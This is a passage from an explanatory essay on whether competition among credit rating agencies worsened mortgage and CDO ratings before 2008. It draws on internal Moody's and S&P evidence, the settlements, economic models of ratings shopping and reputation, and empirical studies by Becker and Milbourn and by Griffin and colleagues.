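Competition also came up when Moody's revised its assumptions about how likely a CDO's assets were to default together. In March 2004 an analyst who had been talking to banks warned that Moody's would not get to rate any of their synthetic CDOs unless its required cushions were compatible with S&P's. When Moody's tested its new assumptions and models, two CDOs made of RMBS needed smaller cushions than before, but a CDO that held other CDOs came out riskier. In February 2005 managers noted that the changes had made Moody's more competitive, and were amazed that it was still stricter than S&P.

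Moody's management understood the problem by October 2007, when a memorandum to the board said that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. The memorandum described safeguards that Moody's had built to stop teams from lowering standards to win market share, but said they did not solve the problem. The House committee attributed it to Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive, while the Senate exhibits list the firm's chief risk officer as its author.

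McDaniel, Moody's chief executive, had told staff a month earlier that S&P and Fitch "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and rated all of the lower slices investment grade. He said Moody's had refused to rate some of them and nobody cared. He was defending his firm after the event, but his account fits how the market worked, because a bank that needed two ratings could get them from the other two agencies.

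### S&P

Raiter complained that S&P let its mortgage model, LEVELS, go out of date. The first statistical version, in 1996, used data on about 500,000 loans, and an update a few years later used 900,000. His group then developed versions based on 2.5 million and 10 million loans, but S&P never released them. He testified that by 2004 and 2005, S&P lacked the data to track subprime loans and the newer kinds of mortgage.

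Raiter said this happened because management wanted higher profits and lower expenses. That motive differs somewhat from fear of losing deals, since a monopoly can underfund research too. But in an email from March 2005, a month before Raiter left, an S&P employee did blame competition, writing that the firm could have released version 6.0 of the model months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage" its figures for subprime and Alt-A loans "to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime.) According to the same exchange, S&P had known for some time that it needed to raise its requirements for the lower grades.

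One S&P employee warned in June 2005 that changing the criteria to "get the deal" put the whole franchise at risk. Fear of losing business evidently did not always stop S&P from tightening its standards. In July 2006, it increased the cushion its mortgage model required for BBB subprime securities by 40%, even though an email two months earlier had passed on a warning that S&P's ratings could end up five notches behind Moody's and kill its residential mortgage business. But S&P applied the new standard only to new securities. Levin thought that retesting the old ones would have led to downgrades and angered both issuers and investors.

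The CDO model provides the clearest evidence of commercial influence at S&P, because the firm accepted the facts in a 2015 Justice Department *Statement of Facts*. In 2004 S&P was preparing a new version of the model, E3. The head of the CDO group wanted it to do little harm to S&P's business in CDOs with junk-rated assets, and to raise the ratings of CDOs with investment-grade assets by two or three notches so that S&P could win more of that market. He pushed back against a senior analyst's proposals because he believed they would lose S&P business. S&P tried out one of the group head's own ideas on customers but never adopted it.

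In July 2005 S&P showed several banks E3, its new model for rating CDOs. One bank replied that S&P's existing model gave the most generous ratings of the three agencies for CDOs with weaker assets, and that S&P would lose this advantage with E3. The bank also said S&P would not gain business in CDOs with stronger assets, because Moody's and Fitch already rated those more generously. S&P treated this comparison as a reason for delay, and the manager in charge reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release.

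Commercial worries also affected downgrades. By November 2006 the head of the S&P team that monitored RMBS ratings was circulating a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble". On February 7, 2007, the team proposed a public warning on the lower slices of about 30 deals. Five days later a committee that included people who rated new deals cut this to 18 slices from 11 deals. The head of the team wrote immediately afterwards that she was fine with the result, but several colleagues recalled her regularly complaining that executives would not let her downgrade subprime securities because they feared for the ratings business. S&P continued to rate CDOs full of these securities until July, without adjusting for the downgrades it expected.

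The most quoted S&P messages are less informative than these facts. In April 2007 two employees agreed that the model did not capture half the risk of a deal, and one joked that S&P would rate a deal "structured by cows". S&P did rate the deal they were discussing, but the exchange does not show why. Other employees saw the firm differently. One wrote in July 2007 that he had never seen a more ethical organisation and that if anything brought S&P down it would be arrogance, not greed.

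### Fitch

Very little evidence exists about what went on inside Fitch. The exhibits from the Senate hearing include only one internal Fitch email, about the troubled CDOs of the firm that managed Vertical. The SEC did examine Fitch, and Lori Richards, an SEC official, said the examinations had found shortcomings at every firm examined.

Fitch had not rated most of the AAA securities that Cordell and colleagues studied. The evidence is mixed on whether this was because Fitch was stricter. The bank that S&P consulted in 2005 thought Fitch more generous than E3 on CDOs with strong assets, and McDaniel accused Fitch of giving investment grades to everything. Another possible explanation is that banks generally needed two ratings and investors were used to Moody's and S&P, so Fitch was the easiest agency to leave out, whatever its standards were.

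### The settlements

The United States sued S&P in 2013, and 19 states and the District of Columbia also sued. S&P settled all the suits in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half as a federal penalty and half for the states and the District. Moody's settled with the federal government, 21 states and the District in January 2017 for almost $864 million. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Moody's splits this into a federal penalty of $437.5 million and $426.3 million in compensation to the states.

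The two sides described the result differently. The Justice Department announced that S&P had settled for defrauding investors, and one of its officials said the facts S&P had admitted made clear its unlawful role in the crisis. McGraw Hill Financial (2015), S&P's parent company, pointed out that the settlement contained no findings that S&P had broken the law, and said the parties had settled to avoid the delay and expense of more litigation. But S&P had to withdraw its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for S&P's 2011 downgrade of the United States. Moody's (2017) said that it stood behind the integrity of its ratings and had admitted no liability.

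The firms acknowledged conduct that was damaging but fell short of fraud. S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected when and how it updated its CDO model. Moody's acknowledged that it had used a looser Aaa standard than the one it published, and that it had given managing directors targets for both market share and rating quality and left them to manage the tension. Neither firm conceded in its statement of facts that it had sold a particular grade to a particular client. The commercial pressure they described mainly affected the models and standards, and through them every deal they were used to rate.

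Moody's also acknowledged a serious fault that had no obvious link to competition. From 2001 it rated RMBS with a tool that did not calculate the expected loss on slices below Aaa, although it told investors that its ratings measured expected loss. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a colleague's first check had found the ratings "4 notches off".

S&P's payment was about two and a half times its structured finance revenue for 2007, and Moody's paid about a quarter of its revenue for 2015. But these payments came due eight to ten years after the agencies had earned most of the fees. One witness told Levin's subcommittee that a banker once answered a question about a deal with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone."

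## Why can more rating agencies produce worse ratings?

Moody's and S&P staff worried about losing deals to each other, but that does not prove that a single agency would have produced better ratings, because a monopolist paid by issuers would also gain by pleasing them. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of competition with mathematical models in which they vary only the number of agencies.

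In these models, extra agencies can do harm in three ways. An issuer with more ratings to choose from can publish a more flattering one, even if every agency is honest. An agency may knowingly rate a bad security as good because it earns nothing if it doesn't. And an agency that expects to share its future business with rivals has less to lose if investors catch it inflating ratings. The amount of harm depends heavily on what investors understand.

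### Honest agencies and selective issuers

Suppose three agencies each estimate the quality of a bond. Each agency is right on average, but sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh. If the issuer sees all three estimates and publishes only the highest, the published rating will usually be too high, even though every agency was honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) bases its theory of rating inflation on this effect.

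The size of the effect depends on how much the agencies' errors vary. Let *s* be the standard deviation of each agency's error, which is roughly its typical size, and suppose the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated how far the best of several such estimates overstates the truth, with a manager choosing among projects by estimated value in mind. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The overstatement is largest when the projects are equally good, because error alone then decides which one looks best. Ratings of a single bond fit that case, since every agency is estimating the same thing.

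Mortgage securities generally needed two ratings to sell, so the last column of the table gives the average overstatement when an issuer publishes the two highest ratings, calculated from the same statistics.

| Agencies consulted | Issuer publishes the highest rating | Issuer publishes the two highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 0.42*s* |
| 4 | 1.03*s* | 0.66*s* |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 0.83*s* |

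If *s* is two notches, the best of three ratings is 1.7 notches too high on average. When a security needs two ratings and only two agencies exist, the issuer must use both, so the bias is zero. A third agency creates bias by letting the issuer leave out the lowest rating. A careful investor could still avoid this bias by using the lower of the two published ratings, which is the middle one of the three and therefore right on average. With five agencies, even the lower published rating would be about half of *s* too high on average.

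Agencies that use similar data and methods also make similar errors, which leaves issuers less to choose from. Each agency's error then has one part that all the agencies share and another part of its own. If *r* is the correlation between any two agencies' errors, the agency's own part has a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − *r*). An issuer can only pick among these own parts, so:

average overstatement = figure from the table × √(1 − *r*)

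With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is one half, so the best of three ratings overstates by 0.42*s* instead of 0.85*s*. But the shared part of the error, with a standard deviation of 0.87*s*, remains in every rating the issuer might publish. When agencies think alike, issuers gain less from shopping for ratings, but investors have less protection against a mistake the agencies share.

Selection among honest opinions can explain only a modest part of the errors in mortgage ratings. Moody's downgrades in 2008 averaged 5.8 notches. Choosing the best two of three ratings would produce ratings that much too high only if *s* were about 14 notches, the distance from AAA to B. The CDO losses that Cordell and colleagues compared also suggest that selection played a limited role. Issuers with ratings from all three agencies had not hidden any, yet their AAA slices did about as badly as those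 Fitch had not rated.

### Why complex securities invite shopping

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the early 1970s, so any account of the trouble based on ratings shopping needs a reason why it came so late. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the securities changed. Banks issued less than $10 billion of structured finance CDOs in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006. In the model, a complex security is one that is hard to rate, so *s* is large.

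The issuer can privately buy one preliminary rating and see it before deciding whether to buy another. It then publishes one, both or neither, and investors bid for the security. Hiding a low rating makes the security look more valuable, but publishing it gives investors more information, which lowers their risk and raises what they will pay.

The numbers from one of Skreta and Veldkamp's examples illustrate the choice, leaving out interest and fees. Investors initially expect the security to pay 10, and they give that belief twice the weight of a single rating. They also subtract something for risk, and the subtraction shrinks as they see more ratings:

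price = (2 × 10 + sum of published ratings − 2.5) / (2 + number of published ratings)

With no rating, the price is 8.75. A first rating of 10.5 raises it to 9.33. If the second rating is 10, publishing both raises the price to 9.50, so the issuer publishes it even though it is lower than the first. If the second rating is 9, publishing both gives 9.25, which is less than 9.33, so the issuer withholds it.

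Two agencies will nearly always agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by shopping for ratings. As a security becomes harder to rate, the two ratings differ more, and the issuer more often benefits from hiding the lower one. The bias therefore grows with complexity until the ratings are so noisy that investors give them almost no weight. Issuers then stop buying ratings, and the bias disappears. An issuer that intends to shop may even prefer to design a more complex security, to have a wider range of ratings to choose from.

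In this model, adding agencies never reduces the bias, and it increases the bias if issuers consult the additional agencies. Competition may also make preliminary ratings cheaper, which encourages issuers to collect more of them.

This argument assumes that investors do not allow for the selection. Skreta and Veldkamp defend this assumption by arguing that investors had learned what ratings meant from simple bonds, and would need to see a long run of defaults on complex ones to notice a change. That is plausible for the years before 2007 but much less so afterwards. They also concede that the mortgage ratings might have been unbiased, and that the agencies might all have made the same unlucky error.

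### What informed investors can correct

Investors who know about ratings shopping can pay less for securities they suspect. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) assume fully rational investors and honest agencies, and find that the effect of shopping depends on whether investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached.

If investors know which agencies rated a security, ratings shopping fails, because they assume that any unpublished rating was low. Issuers with high ratings therefore always publish them, which confirms investors' suspicion about the ratings that remain unpublished. Economists call this unraveling.

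If investors cannot see whom the issuer approached, a single high rating is ambiguous. The issuer may have bought only one rating, or it may be hiding a second. Suppose a project costs $100 million, and is worth $120 million if good and $60 million if bad. Half of all projects are good, and each agency is right 80% of the time. On these assumptions:

- A project with one high rating and no other is worth $108 million on average.
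- A project with one high and one low rating is worth $90 million, because the two ratings cancel out.
- Two high ratings make a project worth about $116 million.

Now let half of the issuers with a high first rating go on to buy a second, and hide it if it is low. About a quarter of the projects that show a single high rating then have a low one in a drawer. Rational investors pay for the mixture:

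price = $108 million − 0.24 × ($108 million − $90 million) ≈ $103.6 million

The investors pay the right price on average, so they lose nothing overall. But they underpay issuers that stopped at one rating and overpay issuers that hid a bad one. An overpaid issuer makes $3.6 million by selling a project that costs $100 million and is worth $90 million, so money goes into projects that nobody would fund if all the ratings were public. Issuers also spend more on ratings than the ratings are worth, and the agencies profit from the secrecy.

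The discount limits how many issuers shop for ratings. If every issuer with a high first rating bought a second, investors would know that a lone high rating meant a hidden low one, and would refuse to pay the $100 million. Shopping survives because some issuers stop at one rating, so a lone high rating doesn't always mean a low one was hidden. Similarly, in mortgage securities, a missing Fitch rating was only weak evidence that Fitch had objected, since banks often left Fitch out even when it hadn't.

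### Selling a good rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an issuer, one or two rating agencies that can lie, and two groups of investors. Trusting investors take ratings at face value. They might be pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on the fund's returns. Sophisticated investors, such as hedge funds, understand the agencies' incentives. A security is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. Investors buy two units if they are confident the security is good, and at most one otherwise.

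The game runs in five steps:

1. Each agency announces its fee.
2. The agency studies the security and forms a private view, which is correct with probability *e*. It then offers the issuer a report of "good" or "bad", whatever its view.
3. The issuer sees the report, decides whether to buy and publish it, and sets a price for the security.
4. Investors decide how much to buy.
5. The security pays or defaults. After a default, investors find out whether the agency lied, and if it did they ignore its ratings from then on.

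No issuer will pay for a report of "bad", so an agency that thinks poorly of a security earns nothing by being honest. By reporting "good" it earns the fee but puts its future profits at risk. If those are worth *R*, the agency lies when:

fee > *e* × *p* × *R*

The right-hand side is the agency's expected loss of reputation. *R* is what the agency would lose, and *e* × *p* is the chance that a security it believes to be bad will default.

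Suppose the fee is $500,000, the agency's future profits are worth $20 million, and its private view is right 90% of the time. If bad securities default 10% of the time, the expected cost of lying is $1.8 million, so the agency stays honest. If a boom in house prices helps weak borrowers avoid default and the default rate falls to 2%, the expected cost drops to $360,000, which is less than the fee, so lying becomes profitable. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also conclude in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that ratings are less accurate in booms, using a model in which fees, default rates and the competition for analysts all change with the economy.

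Trusting investors affect the other side of the inequality. Sophisticated investors ignore a rating they know the agency would give to anything, so the issuer sells an overrated security only to trusting investors, at a price the others refuse. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. Trusting investors are probably more common in a boom, because checking for oneself seems pointless when almost every security pays out. Large and frequent issuers also give an agency more reason to inflate ratings, which is worrying in a market as concentrated as subprime RMBS.

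Adding a second agency both weakens and strengthens the incentive to lie. An issuer will pay less for a second good rating than for the first, so each agency's fee falls and it gains less by lying. But each agency also has less future profit to protect by being honest. Bolton and his co-authors do not find that a second agency generally makes lying more likely. The harm comes from issuers shopping for ratings, and it occurs even when the agencies tell the truth.

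Suppose half of all securities are good and each honest agency is right 80% of the time. With one agency, half of all securities get a good rating, and 80% of those really are good. With two agencies whose errors are independent, 66% of securities get at least one good rating, but only 73% of those are good. The extra securities are the ones on which the agencies disagreed, and they are as likely to be bad as good. The issuer publishes the good rating and hides the other, and trusting investors buy. The second rating is informative, since 94% of securities with two good ratings are good. But trusting investors draw no conclusion from a missing rating, so they miss much of this information. Bolton and colleagues prove that one honest agency serves the market better than two if there are enough trusting investors for issuers to target.

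The model describes lies about single deals, but the evidence from Moody's and S&P mostly concerns loosened standards and delayed rating models. The same calculation applies to loosening a standard, and the temptation may be stronger, because a loose standard helps to win fees on every deal and the agency can plausibly blame an honest mistake when the securities default. Bolton and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat extreme" to assume that investors can always identify a lie after a default. If investors often can't, the expected cost of lying is lower than the formula implies.

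### Building a reputation and spending it

The agencies said their reputations kept them honest. In the models, a reputation is worth the future profits that depend on it, and rivals can take some of those profits. Suppose an agency's future business is worth $100 million, and inflating a set of ratings would bring in an extra $3 million now, with a 5% chance of being caught and losing that business. The expected loss is $5 million, so the agency refuses. If a rival will take half of the future business anyway, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million, and inflating the ratings is profitable. This assumes that competition doesn't reduce the $3 million gain. If competition halves that gain too, the agency stays honest.

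Reputation may fail to discipline even an agency with no rivals. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that it works only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than complex securities. When complex securities become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. It can earn trust with accurate ratings and then profit from inflated ones. S&P moved toward this risk before the crisis, as structured finance rose from 36% of its ratings revenue in 2002 to 48% in 2007.

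*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) adds a second agency to this kind of model. Each agency is either honest by nature or strategic, and a strategic agency lies when lying is profitable. Investors cannot tell which type an agency is, and its reputation is the probability they assign to its being honest. That probability rises when the agency refuses to rate a project and falls when a project it rated highly fails. Each issuer goes to only one agency, so issuers cannot shop for ratings, and any harm from competition must come through reputation.

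In the model, a strategic agency lies most when its reputation is either very poor or very good. An agency with a very poor reputation has little future business to protect. If its reputation is very good, investors blame a failure on bad luck, so it has less to fear from one. Suppose half of all projects are good, good projects succeed 70% of the time, bad ones always fail, and a strategic agency gives good ratings to 60% of bad projects. If investors are 50% sure that an agency is honest, the failure of one project it rated good cuts their confidence to 25%. If they are 95% sure, it cuts their confidence only to 86%.

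A rival affects the agency in two opposing ways. Some projects are so expensive that investors will fund them only if the more trusted agency rates them well, so the leader gets all of that business. The prospect of gaining or losing the lead encourages honesty, especially when the agencies' reputations are close. But the agencies also split a market of fixed size, which makes any reputation less valuable. Camanho and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that the second effect is usually stronger. Averaged over all the reputations a rival might have, competition always led to more rating inflation.

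These results come from particular parameter values and depend heavily on the assumption that the market's size is fixed. The mortgage securities market grew very quickly until 2007, so an agency could lose market share and still expect more business than before. Rapid growth should have made reputations more valuable and ratings more honest. Perhaps it didn't because managers expected the boom to end, or expected to have left by then. In a two-period version of the model by Bolton and colleagues, agencies inflate ratings more when future profits matter less, as they do towards the end of a boom.

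### When the rules reward the grade itself

Reputation can discipline an agency only if buyers care whether its ratings are accurate. Many buyers of AAA securities instead wanted the grade to satisfy the rules on capital and permitted investments. In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), Opp, Opp and Harris modelled the effect of such rules when investors are rational and not misled by the ratings.

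An agency in this model sells both information and the regulatory benefit of a high rating. Information is costly to produce and valuable only if the agency turns some issuers away. Buyers get the regulatory benefit whether or not the rating is accurate. If a AAA rating saves the buyers of a bond $2 million in capital costs, they will pay up to $2 million more for the bond, even if they know the agency never examined it. The issuer can share this gain with the agency. A small regulatory benefit may make ratings more or less informative. When the benefit is large enough, the agency earns more by giving high ratings without investigating, and its ratings stop being informative.

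Rating-based rules can encourage inflated ratings even without competition or trusting investors, but rivalry probably makes the problem worse. Under the NRSRO rules, a AAA from a lenient agency was often worth as much to a regulated buyer as one from a strict agency. An issuer selling mainly to such buyers had little reason to pay for a stricter rating. The agencies could then compete for its business by requiring a smaller cushion against losses or charging a lower fee, neither of which would make the ratings more accurate.

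### When another agency helps

Competition between rating agencies works well in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model if investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached. No useful information stays hidden, the agencies undercut each other's fees, and issuers buy only as many ratings as are worth their cost. The only difference from the version with secret approaches is that issuers cannot hide the results of their search.

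A second agency also helps if it makes ratings honest. Bolton and colleagues show that two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, even with some ratings shopping. Competition can make them truthful by pushing fees down until lying is no longer profitable. But this happens only when few investors are trusting, and it is most likely when a second rating adds little to the first, because agencies can then charge least for it. The advantage disappears in their two-period version, which derives the agencies' future profits within the model. There, one agency lies under the same conditions as two, and the monopoly is always better.

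The effect also depends on the new agency's reputation. In the model by Camanho and colleagues, a rival with a very poor reputation can make the incumbent more honest, because it poses some threat but takes little business. A trustworthy rival can help if investors have almost no faith in the incumbent. A rival with the same reputation as the incumbent always makes the market as a whole worse off.

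Competition may also lead issuers to work harder to make their projects sound, because more agencies will examine them. In Bizzotto's model, issuers hire every available agency, so investors see more ratings when there are two agencies than when there is one. Competition can then induce more effort from issuers than monopoly does, provided the agencies care little about their reputations. If they care a lot, a monopoly induces more effort, because competing agencies do not get the full benefit of a reputation for honesty.

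Competition may work differently among advisers who deal directly with their customers. In an earlier paper, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro studied banks that advise investors about the banks' own products, and found that competition reduced the incentive to oversell because accurate advice helped a bank stand out from its rivals. Rating agencies have less reason to stand out this way, since an issuer can buy ratings from several of them and publish only those it likes. The same economists calculate that two agencies would be better than one if issuers had to buy and publish both ratings.

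## Does the evidence show that competition lowered rating quality?

In the corporate bond market, Fitch grew from a minor firm into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P in about ten years, so economists can compare ratings under weaker and stronger competition. They can't do this for mortgage securities, because Fitch was already well established in that market before the boom. Researchers studying CDOs have instead asked whether Moody's and S&P adjusted their ratings to match each other.

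### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Becker and Milbourn used about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006 to calculate Fitch's share of ratings in each industry and year. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in the first half of the period to 42% in the second, but in transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition affects Moody's and S&P's ratings, those ratings should have changed more in real estate than in transport. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected every industry in the same year, such as a recession, and of any lasting difference between industries.

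Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose where Fitch grew. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), companies' ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, as if about one company in five had moved up a notch. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself at other times and allowed for changes in its accounts, the estimate fell to the equivalent of one company in nine moving up a notch, with weaker statistical support. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a better rating.

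The ratings also became less informative about bond yields. In the half of the sample where Fitch's share was lower, ratings accounted for 14% of the variation in yields that other factors had left unexplained, compared with 8% in the other half.

The most striking results are about defaults. The table shows the relative chance that a company would be in default three years later, based on S&P's ratings.

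| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Speculative grade compared with investment grade | B+ compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 7.7 times as likely | 2.4 times as likely |
| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| High (31%) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

The fall in the ratio from 7.7 to 2.2 probably exaggerates the effect of competition, because the calculation does not control for year or industry. Becker and Milbourn's coefficients imply that the default rate of speculative-grade companies fell from about 2.4% where Fitch's share was low to 1.0% where it was high, while the rate for investment-grade companies rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Rating inflation could explain the small rise but not the large fall. If an agency moves its safest speculative-grade companies up to investment grade, the remaining ones are riskier on average, so the default rate should rise in both groups.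 Part of the change in the ratio probably reflects timing, since Fitch's share was highest in the later years, after the wave of corporate defaults in 2001 and 2002.

Even after controlling for the year, the industry and each company's accounts, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings lost almost two thirds of their power to predict default as Fitch's share rose from low to high. But when they also let that power vary by year and by industry, the estimate shrank and was only weakly significant. The data contained just 186 defaults, 40 of them by companies with investment-grade ratings, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

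### Did Fitch cause the change?

Rating shopping cannot explain why Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Both agencies have a policy of rating essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and they covered more than 99.95% of the bonds that Fitch rated. A company therefore could not get rid of a low rating from Moody's or S&P by adding one from Fitch. Companies that added a Fitch rating tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two, which would make the effect of competition look smaller than it was.

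Becker and Milbourn found little evidence that Fitch expanded fastest in industries that were doing well and deserved better ratings. They compared its share with the number of ratings, the amount of debt and the profits in each industry, in the same year and in earlier and later years. Only one of the 25 relationships was even weakly significant, about what chance would produce. There is also little sign that Fitch won business more easily in industries where defaults were hard to predict, since accounting figures predicted defaults about equally well whether its share was high or low.

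Becker and Milbourn also tried to remove the influence of events after 1995 by replacing Fitch's actual share with a predicted one. They started from Fitch's share of each industry in 1995 and assumed it rose steadily to 35.5% in 2006. If Fitch had 5% of an industry in 1995, its predicted share in 2000 was about 19%, whatever its actual share. Ratings also rose with the predicted share, and by more than in the original comparison, but the estimates varied so much that Becker and Milbourn trusted only the direction. The method also assumes that industries where Fitch started small were not going to improve for some other reason.

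Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenged the result on these grounds. They also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but found no relation between that share and ratings once they controlled for unobservable industry effects. Suppose a change in the law makes an industry's future income more secure. Its companies' ratings may rise before their accounts improve, and Fitch may expand there at the same time because the companies are issuing more bonds. Ratings and Fitch's share would then rise together even if Moody's and S&P ignored Fitch.

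Most of Becker and Milbourn's comparisons already removed fixed differences between industries, so the objection matters mainly for traits that change over time. The objection is also strongest against their finding that ratings rose. An industry that is becoming safer should have higher ratings, but those ratings have no obvious reason to become worse at predicting defaults. But the default evidence is fragile, so it cannot settle the dispute. A review, *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), calls the effect of competition on corporate ratings an open question. Kee-Hong Bae co-wrote both the review and the critique.

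The review also describes a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, who tested whether agencies delayed downgrades to please clients. If an agency delays, investors notice the company's trouble first and its bonds lose value before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Investors anticipated downgrades less for large issuers, which paid the most in fees, than for others. This suggests that the agencies cared more about their reputations than about protecting big clients, at least while Fitch was still fairly small.

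On balance, evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023), a university summary of research on the global agencies, reports that their ratings were stricter where they had more market power. In Japan, S&P's ratings rose relative to its ratings elsewhere after a local rival, JCR, gained the American NRSRO label. But JCR's market share fell from about 70% to 60% after 2007, so it is less clear that the label put S&P under more competitive pressure.

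The effect of competition may also depend on who the rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines government ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did.

### A rival that was stricter

The clearest case of a new agency adding useful information is in insurance, where A.M. Best had a monopoly on rating insurers until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that S&P applied stricter standards than A.M. Best and targeted the better companies within each of A.M. Best's grades.

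Suppose A.M. Best, as a monopolist, gives the same grade to insurers whose chance of failure ranges from 0.2% to 1%. Customers who see only the grade will treat them all as average, at perhaps 0.6%. An insurer at 0.2% would gain from a second, tougher rating that an insurer at 1% could not get. A new agency can therefore win clients by being strict, and its ratings help customers tell apart insurers with the same A.M. Best grade.

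This does not directly contradict Becker and Milbourn's result. Doherty and his co-authors studied a move from one agency to two, and their main finding is about the new agency's standards. Becker and Milbourn studied a move from two agencies to three, and asked how the existing agencies responded. Doherty and his co-authors also judged S&P's strictness against a model of the rating each insurer deserved, so their result depends partly on that model.

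Fitch had less reason to be strict, because bond issuers mostly wanted a third rating to help their bonds qualify as investment grade. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a 2012 study by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann of companies that already had ratings from Moody's and S&P. An extra rating from Fitch generally did not lower the yield on a company's bonds. But when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade and Fitch decided that it was, the yield was about 0.4 percentage points lower. Investors seem to have valued Fitch's rating mainly for its effect under the investment rules, and a strict rating would not have helped a bond qualify under them.

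### Shopping or catering in CDOs?

Unlike companies, banks selling CDOs could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the private information an agency needed to rate the CDO. This made shopping possible and gave agencies a reason for catering, which means loosening their own standards to match a rival's.

The two practices should affect how securities with one and two AAA ratings perform in different ways. If agencies stick to their standards and banks shop, a security with only one AAA rating is suspicious, because another agency may have refused to rate it AAA. Securities with two AAA ratings should then do better. If agencies cater, the second AAA rating proves little, because the agency may have given it only to avoid losing the deal.

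Benmelech and Dlugosz found early downgrades among securities with one rating, which fits the shopping explanation. Their data came from the hedge fund Pershing Square, which had listed the assets of 534 CDOs covered by two bond insurers, MBIA and Ambac. The 30,499 securities in the data were mostly mortgage securities that the CDOs had bought, not slices of the CDOs themselves.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found the opposite in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). They examined 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA slices worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85% of this amount. Of the slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value received AAA from both.

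Investors behaved as if banks were shopping for ratings. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on the AAA slices of CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies. Using a slightly smaller estimate of 0.04 points, Griffin and colleagues calculated that a second rating raised the price of an average deal by about $1.5 million. The rating fee was about $500,000, so a bank had good reason to buy a second rating even if it contained no new information.

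CDOs with two ratings did worse than CDOs with one. When S&P had rated a CDO without Moody's, the odds of an S&P downgrade by June 2010 were about half as high as when both agencies had rated it. For CDOs that only Moody's had rated, the odds of a Moody's downgrade were not clearly different. Griffin and colleagues also counted events of default, which, unlike downgrades, do not depend on an agency's judgment. An event of default occurs when a CDO breaks a condition in its prospectus, for example by failing to pay interest. The odds of one were 0.37 times as high for CDOs with a single rating, after allowing for their type, year of issue and initial yield.

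| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Securities held inside CDOs | AAA slices of the CDOs themselves |
| Sample | 534 insured CDOs, issued 2005 to 2007 | 2,790 CDOs, issued 1997 to 2007 |
| Outcome | Downgrades by January 2008 | Downgrades by June 2010, and events of default |
| Which did worse | Securities with one rating | CDOs with ratings from both Moody's and S&P |

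The different dates probably explain part of the conflict. Most of the downgrades came after January 2008, so a count made that month depends heavily on how quickly each agency acted. By June 2010, bad securities had had much more time to fail.

The two studies also looked at different products, so both could be right. A bank might have failed to get a second good rating for a weak slice of an RMBS, but still got two AAA ratings for a CDO containing many such slices. Differences in the CDOs' assets or years of issue explain less of the disagreement. Griffin and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at CDOs built from asset-backed securities, the kind Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied. CDOs with two ratings also did worst in 2006 and 2007, years that both samples cover.

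The poor record of CDOs with two ratings is strong evidence that shopping was not the whole problem, but only indirect evidence of catering. Catering would explain why a second rating was worthless, but not why CDOs with two ratings did worse than those with one. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks may have sought two ratings for their weaker deals, or sold those deals to less sophisticated investors. Only 11% of the CDOs had a single rating from Moody's or S&P, and these may have been unusual in ways not recorded in the data.

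A rule that makes banks publish every rating would help investors if banks are hiding honest low ratings, but not if agencies have already raised their ratings to match a rival's, because then there would be no low rating to publish.

### When the agencies overrode their models

Better evidence of catering comes from comparing the ratings with the agencies' own models. An agency's model calculates the largest share of a CDO that qualifies for a AAA rating. If that share is 70% and the agency rates 80% of the CDO AAA, it has made an upward adjustment of 10 percentage points.

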